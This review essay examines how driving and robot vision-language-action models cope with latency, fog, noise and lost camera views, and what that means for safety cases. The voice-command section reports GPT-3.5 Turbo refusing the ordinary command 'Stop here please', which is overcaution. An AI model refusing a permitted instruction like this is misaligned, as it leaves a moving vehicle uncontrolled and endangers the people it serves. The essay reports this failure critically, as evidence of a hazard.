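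Most of a driving model's parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, can come from a general-purpose model. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that about 7.6 billion of the roughly 11 billion parameters in NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 belong to a backbone from one such model, Qwen3-VL. An engineer who inspected all of NVIDIA's driving data would still not know what the backbone was first trained on. The backbone's identity also needs checking. Jeon and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's paper names Cosmos-Reason 1, which builds on the older Qwen2.5-VL, whereas the released code uses Qwen3-VL. A safety case would have to specify which version its evidence concerns.

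Further training may not be a safe remedy. Feakins and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which training a language model further on seemingly harmless data had unintended effects. Extra training on foggy images could change how a car behaves in sunshine. Driving networks without language have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues trained one such network, LTF, on 2,667 samples from local roads. Its error on recorded data fell, but it drifted out of its lane in both closed-loop trips. The original version had completed every trip.

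If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can replace or withdraw it, leaving the carmaker with test results for a model that no longer drives the car. Keeping a fixed copy on board prevents this, but the carmaker must then decide when to adopt corrections and how much testing to repeat.

### A safety argument with unfinished branches

Feakins and colleagues drew up part of a safety case to find out where evidence is lacking. They used Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing claims and their supporting evidence as a tree. The top claim concerns a feature that a language model controls in a particular vehicle and a defined domain. Below it, they trace one hazard, steering too late, to two possible causes, value misalignment and latency (slow response).

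The term "value alignment" comes from ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, and means that the system's behaviour agrees with human values and intentions. On this branch, the carmaker must show that it chose a suitable model, evaluated it and put guardrails around it. Choosing the model requires both upstream evidence of its general behaviour and downstream evidence from the vehicle, an approach Feakins and colleagues consider largely untested. The evaluation is incomplete because their own test produced repeated errors, so a carmaker would first have to train the model further for its task. The guardrail claim is also incomplete because it is unclear how a safety monitor for such a model would work.

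The latency branch relies on computing hardware, the choice of model, and continuous testing and monitoring. It fails for now because most of the models tested were too slow for safe steering.

ISO/PAS 8800 suggests remedies for misalignment, but a carmaker can't easily apply all of them. It can write the desired values into the prompt, but this safeguard then depends on the model it is meant to constrain. Feakins and colleagues repeat a comparison of this to a fox guarding a henhouse. Training on human feedback is expensive and usually happens before the model reaches the carmaker. If parts of the safety argument are unfinished, the car may still be safe, but its maker can't yet justify saying so.

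### Thirty spoken commands

The evidence for those branches came from Talk2Drive, an open-source research system for controlling a vehicle by voice. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, transcribes the driver's words. A language model reads the transcript together with a prompt for the situation, and its reply selects a script that would operate the vehicle. Feakins and colleagues spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four models, ten each for a highway, a junction and a car park.

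| Model | Mean time, speech to action | Longest time | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request when told "Stop here please". General-purpose assistants are trained to decline some requests before they are used in a car, where that training can create a hazard. A vehicle stays still if its planner refuses to start, as Astra did in the car park, but keeps moving if the planner refuses to stop.

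In another failure, the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the speech recogniser, Whisper, returned an empty transcript, and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered a lane change to the left. A conventional program could have a rule that an empty command means no action, but the model produced a manoeuvre without any instruction.

Some bad transcripts had better outcomes, which makes them easy to overlook. Whisper reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to the single word "you", and Gemini still output a decision to stop. The prompt for the junction probably supplied the missing information. A pass-or-fail test would count this as a success, even though the model received almost none of the driver's instruction.

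A test of thirty commands can show that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs, and Feakins and colleagues present theirs in those terms. The agreement scores are weak evidence of correctness. For "Please speed up", the keyword rules select a lane change to the left, and all four models were scored as agreeing because they chose the same action. The commands were also read aloud live for each model separately, so the results mix differences in transcription with differences between the models. The models ran remotely and received no camera images, and newer models have since superseded them. The test therefore does not provide a failure rate for a VLA in fog.

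### What a slow response costs

Claude Opus 4.5's mean time was 3.65 seconds before rounding. The sight-distance rule, by which a car must be able to react and stop within the distance it can see, shows what that costs. With 100 metres of visibility and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the top speed satisfies

$$3.65\,v + \frac{v^2}{12} = 100, \qquad v \approx 19\ \text{m/s}$$

The slower response limits the top speed to 69 km/h, compared with 105 km/h for a response time of one second. Halving the visibility to 50 metres has the same effect. In fog that thick, the slower response reduces the top speed from 69 to 39 km/h.

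Even this is generous, because a safety rule has to cover slow responses as well as average ones. Gemini's longest response took 105 seconds, which would allow about 3 km/h, slower than walking. But speech recognition accounts for more than a second of each mean response time, and a planner that works from cameras doesn't need it.

Newer general-purpose models are not necessarily faster. In DrivingBench, the median wait for a driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. With Astra, the car typically moved about 4 metres between the camera taking an image and the resulting command taking effect. Each model had only one trial of up to three attempts, and the times include delays from the agent software around the model.

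Models built for driving should be faster, and by NVIDIA's own figure Alpamayo R1 is much faster. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a latency of 99 milliseconds on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card. Generating 40 tokens of written reasoning takes 70 of those milliseconds, and without reasoning the model needs only 29. This counts against the conclusion of Feakins and colleagues that models with step-by-step reasoning are unsuitable for cars, because short reasoning on a fast local computer takes much less time than long reasoning on a remote server.

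The released versions ran more slowly when outside groups timed them. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5 on the same type of card and on Jetson Thor, a compact computer for vehicles and robots. Huang and colleagues ran the same version on an RTX A6000 card in an electric van, and Jeon and colleagues timed Alpamayo 1 on a desktop machine, the DGX Spark. The last column applies the sight-distance rule as if the model's computing time were the whole response time, although a real car would also need time for its cameras and brakes.

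| Model and computer | Time per plan | Top speed at 100 m visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo R1, RTX PRO 6000, NVIDIA's figure | 0.10 s | 123 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1.5, RTX PRO 6000 | 0.72 s | 110 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1.5, test van, ordinary driving software running | 2.0 s (median) | 89 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Jetson Thor | 3.8 s | 68 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1, DGX Spark | about 4 s | 65 km/h |
| Alpamayo 1.5, test van, display software running too | 4.5 s (median) | 61 km/h |

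The gap between NVIDIA's figure and the others presumably reflects faster software, and perhaps a different version of the model. NVIDIA reports about 570 reasoning tokens a second, whereas Li and colleagues measured 56 for the released Alpamayo 1.5. Large differences between set-ups are common. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists another driving VLA, ORION, at about 1.1 seconds on one graphics card and 0.25 on another. On Jetson AGX Orin, an older computer for vehicles, two large driving models in *Trailblazer-F* (2026) took 1.7 and 5.1 seconds. A latency figure is therefore little use in a safety case unless it was measured on the finished vehicle with all its software running.

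It should also cover the whole path from the camera to the finished plan. Huang and colleagues found that another large model in the van, DriveVA, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, or 1.50 seconds including image handling. Because plans arrived at intervals, the image behind the current plan was typically 2.26 seconds old. At 20 metres a second, a car covers 45 metres in that time.

Alpamayo's response time also varies with how much it writes. In the van with ordinary software, 5% of its responses took longer than about 3.5 seconds. Huang and colleagues note that the length of its reasoning depends on the image, but they don't give separate timings for fog. Jeon and colleagues never saw it write more than 20 tokens, which took about two seconds on their machine. The default limit is 256 tokens, which would take 25 seconds at the same rate. A lower limit would give engineers a firm worst-case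 time but could cut the reasoning short.

Faster computation helps, but it may change the plans. Li and colleagues cut Alpamayo 1.5's running time on Jetson Thor from 3.8 to 0.94 seconds, partly by storing most of the parameters at lower precision and reusing earlier calculations. In 100 simulated clips, the collision rate fell from 19% to 15%, while the share of clips with wrong-lane driving rose from 45% to 51%. Differences of that size could be due to chance, but a carmaker would still have to test the faster version as a new planner.

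Other large driving models are slow too. On an idle RTX A6000, Huang and colleagues measured delays of 0.5 to 4.1 seconds for VLAs and for world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop. Smaller driving networks took less than 0.1 seconds. Delay is dangerous whatever kind of network causes it. In simulations for *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving network completed more than 90% of its routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but no more than about 8% with 200 milliseconds.

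### Can a faster controller brake in the meantime?

The language model may not have to handle emergencies. Jeon and colleagues accept that four seconds is too slow for real-time control, but say that a VLA can run alongside a lightweight driving model. A single model can also work at two speeds. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a drone VLA that outputs a movement command in 51 milliseconds and takes about 150 to 165 milliseconds to produce sentences, so the drone can move without waiting for the text.

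Experiments by Huang and colleagues support part of this reply. In simulation, they gave SimLingo, a driving VLA, half a second per plan and repeated its last command whenever the next plan was late. It collided on 80 to 90% of routes. In a separate test, they froze the camera images for up to three seconds at a time but kept supplying the car's current speed and position, and collision rates stayed near normal. In the van, which drove at no more than 14 km/h, LTF completed all three trips when its plans were delayed by an extra second. When the extra delay was two seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

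A controller can thus follow a slightly old path if it knows where the car is now. To brake for a pedestrian who stepped out after the planner computed the path, it also needs its own perception and a rule such as RSS. The response time for emergency braking is then that of the fast controller, and the 3.65 seconds no longer limit the car's speed in the same way. They still matter for hazards that only the language model recognises, such as a police officer's hand signal. A fast controller also doesn't help if fog has corrupted the distances it uses.

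## How does a driving model's plan change when its cameras are degraded?

Researchers can measure how far fog moves a VLA's plan by degrading its camera images, though nobody can calculate the change in advance. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) did this in *Lost in Fog* with Alpamayo R1, which their employer, NVIDIA, developed. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of damage: four strengths of random noise, images at 40% or 160% of normal brightness, and two densities of simulated fog. The light fog corresponds to a visibility of roughly 500 metres and the heavy fog to about 100. They applied the same damage to all the cameras' images at once.

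The test was open-loop, meaning that software compared the model's plan for the next 6.4 seconds with a recording, and no car followed the plan.

### The average error hardly rose, but most plans moved

The usual score in such tests is the average displacement error. For each of the plan's 64 waypoints, software measures the distance between the planned position $\hat p_t$ and the position $p_t$ of the recorded car at the same moment, and then takes the mean:

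$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{t=1}^{64} \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert$$

With clean images, Alpamayo R1's error was 2.00 metres. A plan that continued straight ahead at the car's current speed had an error of 6.32 metres.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also compared each plan with the one the model had produced from the clean images. They counted how many plans moved by more than 5 metres and how often the model's written explanation changed.

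| Damage to the images | Average displacement error | Plans that moved more than 5 m | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Noise, strength 10 | 2.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Brightened | 2.06 m | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Noise, strength 30 | 2.07 m | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| Darkened | 2.06 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
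| Noise, strength 50 | 2.16 m | 61.0% | 45.4% |
| Noise, strength 70 | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |

The heaviest noise added only 0.30 metres to the average error, yet it moved 70.6% of the plans by more than 5 metres. Both can be true because the clean plan, made without noise, is already about 2 metres off. Suppose the recorded car stopped at the line before a junction, the clean plan stops 2 metres short of the line, and the noisy plan stops 2 metres past it. Both final positions are off by 2 metres, but they are 4 metres apart and only the noisy plan puts the car in the junction. A small change in average error therefore doesn't show that the plans are stable, and a plan that shifts hasn't necessarily become worse.

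Degrading the images increased the error most in clips where a mistake would be most serious. In the worst condition, the error rose by 0.36 metres in clips with a stop signal and 0.34 metres in clips where the car followed another vehicle. The car-following clips had a low error of 1.75 metres on clean images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the vehicle ahead gives the model a strong visual cue, so the plan gets worse when noise hides that cue.

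They also fitted a straight line to the results at the four noise levels and offer a rule of thumb that each 10 units of noise adds about 0.05 metres of error. They acknowledge that four points are few. The error rose by 0.06 metres from strength 10 to 30 but by 0.14 metres from 50 to 70, so the line would probably underestimate the error under still heavier noise.

### How far is a 5-metre shift?

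Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a shift of more than 5 metres as enough for a car to leave its lane and cross others at highway speed. Their formula suggests something milder. It takes the norm of the difference between two whole trajectories, which adds up the squared gaps at all 64 waypoints and takes the square root:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} \lVert p_t^{\text{clean}} - p_t^{\text{damaged}} \rVert^2}$$

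If the two plans are the same distance $g$ apart at every waypoint, then $D = 8g$, so a $D$ of 5 metres means a gap of about 0.6 metres. Plans usually separate gradually, however. If the gap grows steadily from zero, the same $D$ means the plans end about 1.1 metres apart. A sideways gap of that size could put a wheel over the lane line, but the car would not cross a lane. A gap along the road would seldom matter except close behind another vehicle or at a stop line.

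The published figures fit this reading. The average distance between two plans can't exceed the sum of their average distances from the recording, which here is at most 2.00 + 2.30 = 4.30 metres. The mean of $D$ over all the damaged images is about 10 metres, so $D$ can't be an average gap per waypoint. Dividing 10 metres by 8 gives about 1.3 metres, which is plausible.

A model also scores worse for driving cautiously. Suppose the recorded car and the clean plan both hold 20 metres a second, and in fog the model plans to slow gently to 18 over the 6.4 seconds. The new plan ends 6.4 metres behind the clean one. Its average displacement error is 2.2 metres and its $D$ is 23 metres, even though slowing down may be the right response to fog. The recorded drivers had no reason to slow down, because the researchers added the fog afterwards.

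Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that caution could explain part of the added error, but argue that it can't explain the large shifts because these become steadily more common as the noise increases. This argument is weak, since a model that slowed more as its images got worse would show the same pattern. They report the size of the shifts but not whether the plans became slower or faster. One of their examples does point away from caution. Under noise, the model's explanation changed from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to continuing in lane because nothing needed attention.

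Alpamayo's output is partly random, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random number generator to the same starting value, or seed, before each clean run and each damaged run. This is a sensible control, but even with the same seed, a tiny change in the image can alter a word in the model's output, after which the rest of the text may differ too. They also report no clean runs with different seeds, so it is unclear how much the plans vary when the cameras are working properly. If the plans from two clean runs differed by more than 5 metres in 15% of the clips, for instance, most of the 18.8% recorded under the mildest noise could be ordinary variation.

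There are hints of such a floor. Light fog and mild noise damage an image in different ways, yet they changed almost the same share of plans. The paper also gives two errors for noise of strength 30, 2.07 metres in the main test and 1.97 metres in a later one. It doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than the 0.07 metres this noise added. But ordinary variation is unlikely to explain a rise from 18.8% to 70.6%, so heavy noise does seem to change the plans. How many of them become dangerous is unknown.

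### Changed explanations as an alarm

Alpamayo's explanations are short, such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead". The plan moved by an average of 21.8 metres when damage to the images changed the explanation, and by 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. Divided by 8, as before, these figures are about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per waypoint.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed. They found that 98.9% of the changed explanations named a different action or object, rather than just rewording the original. They then treated any change as an alarm and checked how well it identified the plans that had moved more than 5 metres.

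| Condition | Large shifts that the alarm caught (recall) | Other plans that set it off (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, strength 10 | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Noise, strength 70 | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% |

The alarm works best under mild noise, which causes the fewest large changes in plan. In heavy fog, about 940 of the 1,996 plans moved by more than 5 metres, and the alarm missed about 380 of them. Priyadershi and Frtunikj hypothesize that when an image contains little information, the part of the model that writes text falls back on common phrases, while the part that produces the trajectory relies more directly on the damaged image.

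A car couldn't use the alarm in this form, because the alarm compares the explanation with one for a clean image of the same moment, and in real fog there is no clean image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small network to predict large shifts from the text, but they haven't tested either idea. The share of false alarms on the road would also depend on how rare dangerous shifts are.

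In one of Priyadershi and Frtunikj's figures, which compares averages for the eight kinds of damage, the correlation between changes in explanations and changes in plans is 0.99. For individual plans the correlation is 0.53, which means that a change of explanation accounts for about 28% of the variation in how far plans move. Neither correlation shows that the explanation governs the plan. As Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge, noise may spoil the image information that both depend on, causing both the wrong explanation and the wrong trajectory.

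In an experiment that comes closer to answering the question, they ran the model again with its text limited to a single token, which left no room for an explanation. Averaged over the clean images and all eight kinds of damage, the error was 2.06 metres with explanations and 2.33 without, which they report as an 11.8% improvement. The error fell most for lane changes, by 0.91 metres. Producing explanations therefore seems to help, but their content may not be the reason. The one-token limit also removes the extra computation that goes into writing them, and perhaps any text of the same length would have helped as much. A more direct test of whether the content matters would insert a false explanation and check whether the plan changes to match.

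The same experiment gives little evidence that explanations protect against noise in particular. The error rose by 0.22 metres between clean images and the heaviest noise, both with and without explanations.

### Attempts to undo the damage

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard treatments for removing noise from the image before the model receives it, including blurring, median filters and JPEG compression. The best of them reduced the average shift by only 0.7 metres, from a starting point of between 21 and 24 metres, and none of the improvements was statistically significant once they had corrected for testing six treatments.

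They also found that filtering reduced the largest shifts by 9.8 metres but increased small ones by 7.9 metres, and concluded that a car should filter only badly damaged images. Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean. When researchers pick out the largest and smallest shifts and measure them again, the largest tend to shrink and the smallest tend to grow, even if filtering does nothing.

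Another approach adjusts the model while the car is driving. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) update a tiny share of a network's parameters after each image. Each update favours parameters that make perception more confident and that would have made the previous plan better predict the car's current position. On average across six learned planners, the method removed about 30% of the increase in collision rate caused by severe noise.

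This could help on the road, but it makes assurance harder because the car would no longer be running the exact network its maker tested. Each drive through fog would produce a slightly different network. Fang and colleagues also warn that greater confidence does not guarantee correct perception.

### Planners with and without a language model

To find out whether the language model itself makes a planner more fragile, researchers have to test different planners on the same degraded images. Many tests of driving VLMs, including DriveBench and *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), don't help with this because they score answers to questions about degraded images, not the car's path.

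In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared trajectories using 5,689 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They simulated darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur at three levels of severity. Two of the planners, UniAD and VAD, are neural networks without a language model, and the others use a VLM. The table gives the percentage of plans that would have led to a collision if everyone else had moved as in the recording.

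| Planner | Language model | Clean | Fog | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| VAD | No | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | Yes | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | Yes | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

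Liao and colleagues conclude that planners with a language model are more robust to damaged sensor data. Their results support this for snow and motion blur but are mixed for fog, where VAD had fewer collisions than DriveVLM and about as many as the camera-only RoboDriveVLM. Their headline figure, a ninefold rise in UniAD's collision rate, is so large in large part because the rate started at only 0.13%, or about seven of 5,689 plans.

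All four VLM planners also use the same underlying VLM with the same training, and Liao and colleagues built two of them, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, from published descriptions. The comparison is therefore between one VLM in several arrangements and two older networks.

Adding lidar and radar helped in fog, even though the researchers degraded the lidar data too. It helped less in the dark. The researchers left the lidar data clean in that test because darkness doesn't affect lidar, but the full system's collision rate still rose from 0.14% to 0.25%. Apparently, a model with a working sensor won't necessarily use it well when its cameras are degraded.

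Damage to the text prompt did more harm than any of the weather conditions. When Liao and colleagues deleted words from the prompt, as a faulty data link might, the collision rate of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM rose from 0.18% to 1.10%. When they added fragments of conversation from inside the car, OpenEMMA failed to produce a usable trajectory for 2,919 of the 5,689 frames. UniAD and VAD have no text prompt, so they can't fail in this way.

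Fang and colleagues provide a second comparison, although their aim was to test their repair method. They tested seven learned planners under the same severe noise in NAVSIM, a simulator that carries out each plan for a few seconds in traffic that doesn't react to the car. The score of the only VLA, DriveVLA-W0, fell one point, from 87.1 to 86.1 out of 100. The other six planners lost between 3.3 and 13.5 points.

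Both comparisons slightly favour the language-model planners, but such results depend heavily on how researchers simulate the damage. For example, when Liao and colleagues tested UniAD on nuScenes drives with simulated fog, its collision rate rose from 0.13% to 0.56%. Fang and colleagues also tested UniAD on nuScenes drives, with fog at their software's highest setting, and measured a rise from 0.29% to only 0.32%.

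### When a blind planner scores well

If a planner's output barely changes in fog, the planner may be good at interpreting foggy images, or it may make little use of its images in any weather.

He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested how much the plans of Impromptu-VLA depend on its camera input. This vision-language-action driving model receives one front camera image and a text description of the car's last three seconds of motion. On nuScenes recordings, its average error was 0.311 metres with the images and 0.333 metres without them, an increase of only 7%. A car's recent motion predicts its next three seconds well enough for the model to score nearly as well without images.

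Some of this robustness may come from the car's recent motion, which the planners receive along with the camera images. OpenEMMA's collision rate stayed at or below its clean-image level in nearly every kind of weather, but it receives the car's speed and curvature over the last five seconds and may have been planning mostly from those. Alpamayo R1 receives the car's recent path, which probably helped to keep its average error close to 2 metres under heavy noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj give the same reason for the result on darkened images, where 39% of the model's explanations changed but its error rose by only about 0.05 metres.

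### Closed-loop tests

Past motion is of little help when a stationary car blocks the lane. He et al. tested Impromptu-VLA in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages dangerous encounters. In one scene with a stationary car ahead, the model began to brake when it had its camera image but continued towards the car without the image.

| Camera input | Safety score (higher is better) | Scenarios with a collision |
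|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise instead of the image | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| No image | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Resolution cut by 75% | 1.132 | 83.9% |
| Resolution cut by 90% | 1.066 | 85.0% |

Cutting the image resolution by 90% lowered the safety score by 31%, but it raised the error in the open-loop test by less than 3%. An engineer with only the open-loop result would have concluded that resolution hardly matters.

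In this test, a very blurred image was worse than no image. If that holds for other models, a car with a badly degraded camera might be safer ignoring it than planning from it. The evidence is thin, however. Impromptu-VLA collided in about three quarters of the scenarios even with clean images, which leaves little room for degraded images to raise the rate. Oddly, replacing the image with noise slightly reduced the collision rate, and so did shuffling large blocks of image data inside the model. He and colleagues tested only one model and did not simulate fog.

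Closed-loop tests also show whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports that its driving VLA often could not. For example, changing lane too early put the car in a position that is rare in the expert driving used for training, and the model sometimes failed to get out of it safely. A short patch of fog could therefore cause trouble that continues after the view clears.

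No published closed-loop test appears to compare planners with and without a language model under the same camera degradation in traffic that reacts to them. *AppleVLM* (2026) comes fairly close. It compares a VLM-based planner with five others in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and separately tests changes in sensor settings, but not degradation such as fog or noise. Fang and colleagues describe a closed-loop run in which UniAD, given degraded images, sideswiped a vehicle that was cutting in, but the example does not include a VLA for comparison.

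The missing closed-loop test with degraded camera images looks feasible. *Language2Drive* (2026) already runs Alpamayo 1.5, SimLingo and several other VLAs in closed loop in CARLA to examine whether they follow instructions, with Alpamayo making a new plan every second. *ICR-Drive* (2026) also tests language-driven planners in closed loop, but it varies the wording of the instructions, not the quality of the images.

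## How do robots behave when their camera views are corrupted or lost?

Closed-loop tests are more common for robot arms than for driving, because a failed grasp in a simulator or laboratory does little harm. Most of these tests use VLAs. An arm can fail in the same way as the driving VLA that changed lane too early and sometimes could not recover. If blur makes the arm reach 2 centimetres too far left, the next image may show a position that is missing from the VLA's training data, even if the blur has cleared.

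### How small errors build up

Suppose an arm needs 500 control steps to put away a cup, and each step has a 0.1% chance of ruining the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

$$(1-q)^T = 0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

where $q$ is the chance of failure per step and $T$ the number of steps. A planner that is right 99.9% of the time therefore fails at about four tasks in ten.

Assuming that failures are independent is too optimistic when an occlusion persists, because a smear on the lens remains in the next image. If it hides the cup for 100 of the 500 steps and raises the chance of failure to 1% in each of them, success falls to about 25%. Retrying also helps less. An arm that grasps the cup 70% of the time would succeed within three independent attempts 97% of the time, but if the smear causes the same misjudgement at every attempt, the second and third add almost nothing.

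*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that mistakes can also compound in models that learn only from recorded demonstrations. If a robot has a probability $q = 0.001$ of making a mistake at each step of a task with $T = 500$ steps, and corrects each mistake at once, the expected number of bad steps is $qT$, or half a step. If one mistake takes the robot into situations that the recordings don't cover and it never recovers, every later step is also bad, and the expected number can approach $qT^2/2$, or 125 steps. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure but quadruples the second.

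They tested π0, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, by adding noise to its movements while leaving the images clean. Noise of only 2.5% of the permitted range cut success from 96% to 52%, and at 5% the robot failed completely.

### Moved cameras and blurred ones

Guo and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. One camera views the whole scene and another sits on the robot's wrist. Good models complete more than 95% of the tasks when the scenes are much like those they trained on.

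*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs after changing those scenes in seven ways: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and "sensor noise". In its headline result, success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the viewpoint and starting pose. Neither change degrades sensing, since the images stay sharp and only the geometry is unfamiliar. Some of the changes were also larger than "modest" suggests, as the camera could end up twice as far from the scene.

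The "sensor noise" column covers four kinds of blur, plus fog, and no electronic noise. Success rates are in per cent.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Blur or fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 |

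π0 nearly stopped working when the arm started in a different pose, but lost only 15 points to blur and fog. UniVLA lost 70. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT make the most useful comparison, because they differ mainly in the wrist camera. Blur and fog cost 20 points with it and 44 without it.

Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found a negative "compositionality gap", meaning that success fell further than the changes' separate effects would predict. By their formula, if each change alone cut success from 100% to 80%, both together would leave less than the 64% expected from independent effects. A safety case based on separate tests of fog and an unfamiliar viewpoint would therefore overestimate how well a robot copes with both at once.

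### Reaching for the usual place

Rewording the instruction did little harm, apparently because the models had learnt which movement belongs to which scene rather than to follow the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one set of tasks hardly changed. Success dropped almost to zero when they asked models for a different object in the same scene, and the arm usually went for the original object.

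A robot that repeats a memorised movement will look robust to fog as long as everything is where it was in training. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports evidence of this from about 196,000 simulated runs. Its 96 test settings, in 12 categories, include corrupted and missing views, as well as delayed images, conflicting camera views and altered scenes. It covers three VLAs and three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop.

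When the target object was masked in the images, π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 97% normally. But when the team moved the target and put another object in its usual place, success fell to 22%, and models often reached for the wrong object in such scenes. The 93% is therefore weak evidence that the model copes with occlusion. As with the driving model that planned almost as well without images, engineers need to test the model on scenes changed so that they require a different action before they can conclude much from its robustness.

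### When a lost view matters most

The same benchmark corrupts whole images for short periods at chosen stages of a task. Losing the image did less harm during the grasp than while the arm was reaching, carrying the object or about to put it down, although the pattern varied. Early losses harmed OpenVLA-OFT most, and losses after the grasp harmed π0 most.

The gripper tends to block the camera just as it closes, but losing the view then does little harm, probably because the arm is already in position and has only to close its fingers. Before that, the model seems to need the gripper in view. Hiding the gripper in the images did more harm than hiding the target, and hiding the gripper and contact areas cut π0.5's average success to 48%. A test that blacks out the camera at random moments would mix harmless moments with dangerous ones, so the test plan should specify when the blackouts occur.

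Success also depends on which camera fails. The next table gives success rates when one camera was missing or supplied old images while the other worked normally.

| Model | Normal | Scene camera missing | Scene camera stale | Wrist camera missing | Wrist camera stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 48.8 | 32.9 | 7.6 | 21.2 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 43.3 | 21.4 | 2.2 | 19.7 |
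| LaWAM (world-action model) | 98.5 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 23.3 |

A robot with two cameras can therefore still fail when it loses one. π0.5 almost always failed without its wrist camera, even though its scene camera worked perfectly, and LaWAM had the opposite weakness. On average, all three VLAs also did worse with delayed images from the scene camera than with none. These averages cover several delays and several ways of removing a view, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that switching off a delayed scene camera could sometimes help if the delay is detected.

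When its cameras fail, a world-action model can also continue from its own predictions. *LIBERO-VPro* tested this by giving one such model, LingBot-VA, a single real image and then only the images it predicted. Its success rate fell from 97% to 54% overall, and from 98% to 22% on the longest tasks. Errors accumulate because each predicted image is the starting point for the next.

### Noise, blur and fog

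Fei and colleagues pooled blur and fog in one column, but the two can have very different effects. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for up to 19 kinds of image damage at the three highest of five severity levels. These are the success rates it reports for π0.5 on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and its Long tasks, which take more steps. With clean images, the model scored 98.4% on Spatial and 92.0% on Long.

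| Damage | Spatial, level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Long, level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 98.4 | 92.0 | 29.8 | 88.4 | 73.2 | 13.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 41.4 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Motion blur | 81.6 | 38.4 | 10.8 | 62.4 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| Fog | 96.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 | 87.6 | 76.4 | 50.2 |

Noise had little effect on the Spatial tasks until the last level, where the success rate fell to 30%. An engineer who extrapolated from tests up to level 4 would have expected a much higher rate. Fog caused a more gradual decline.

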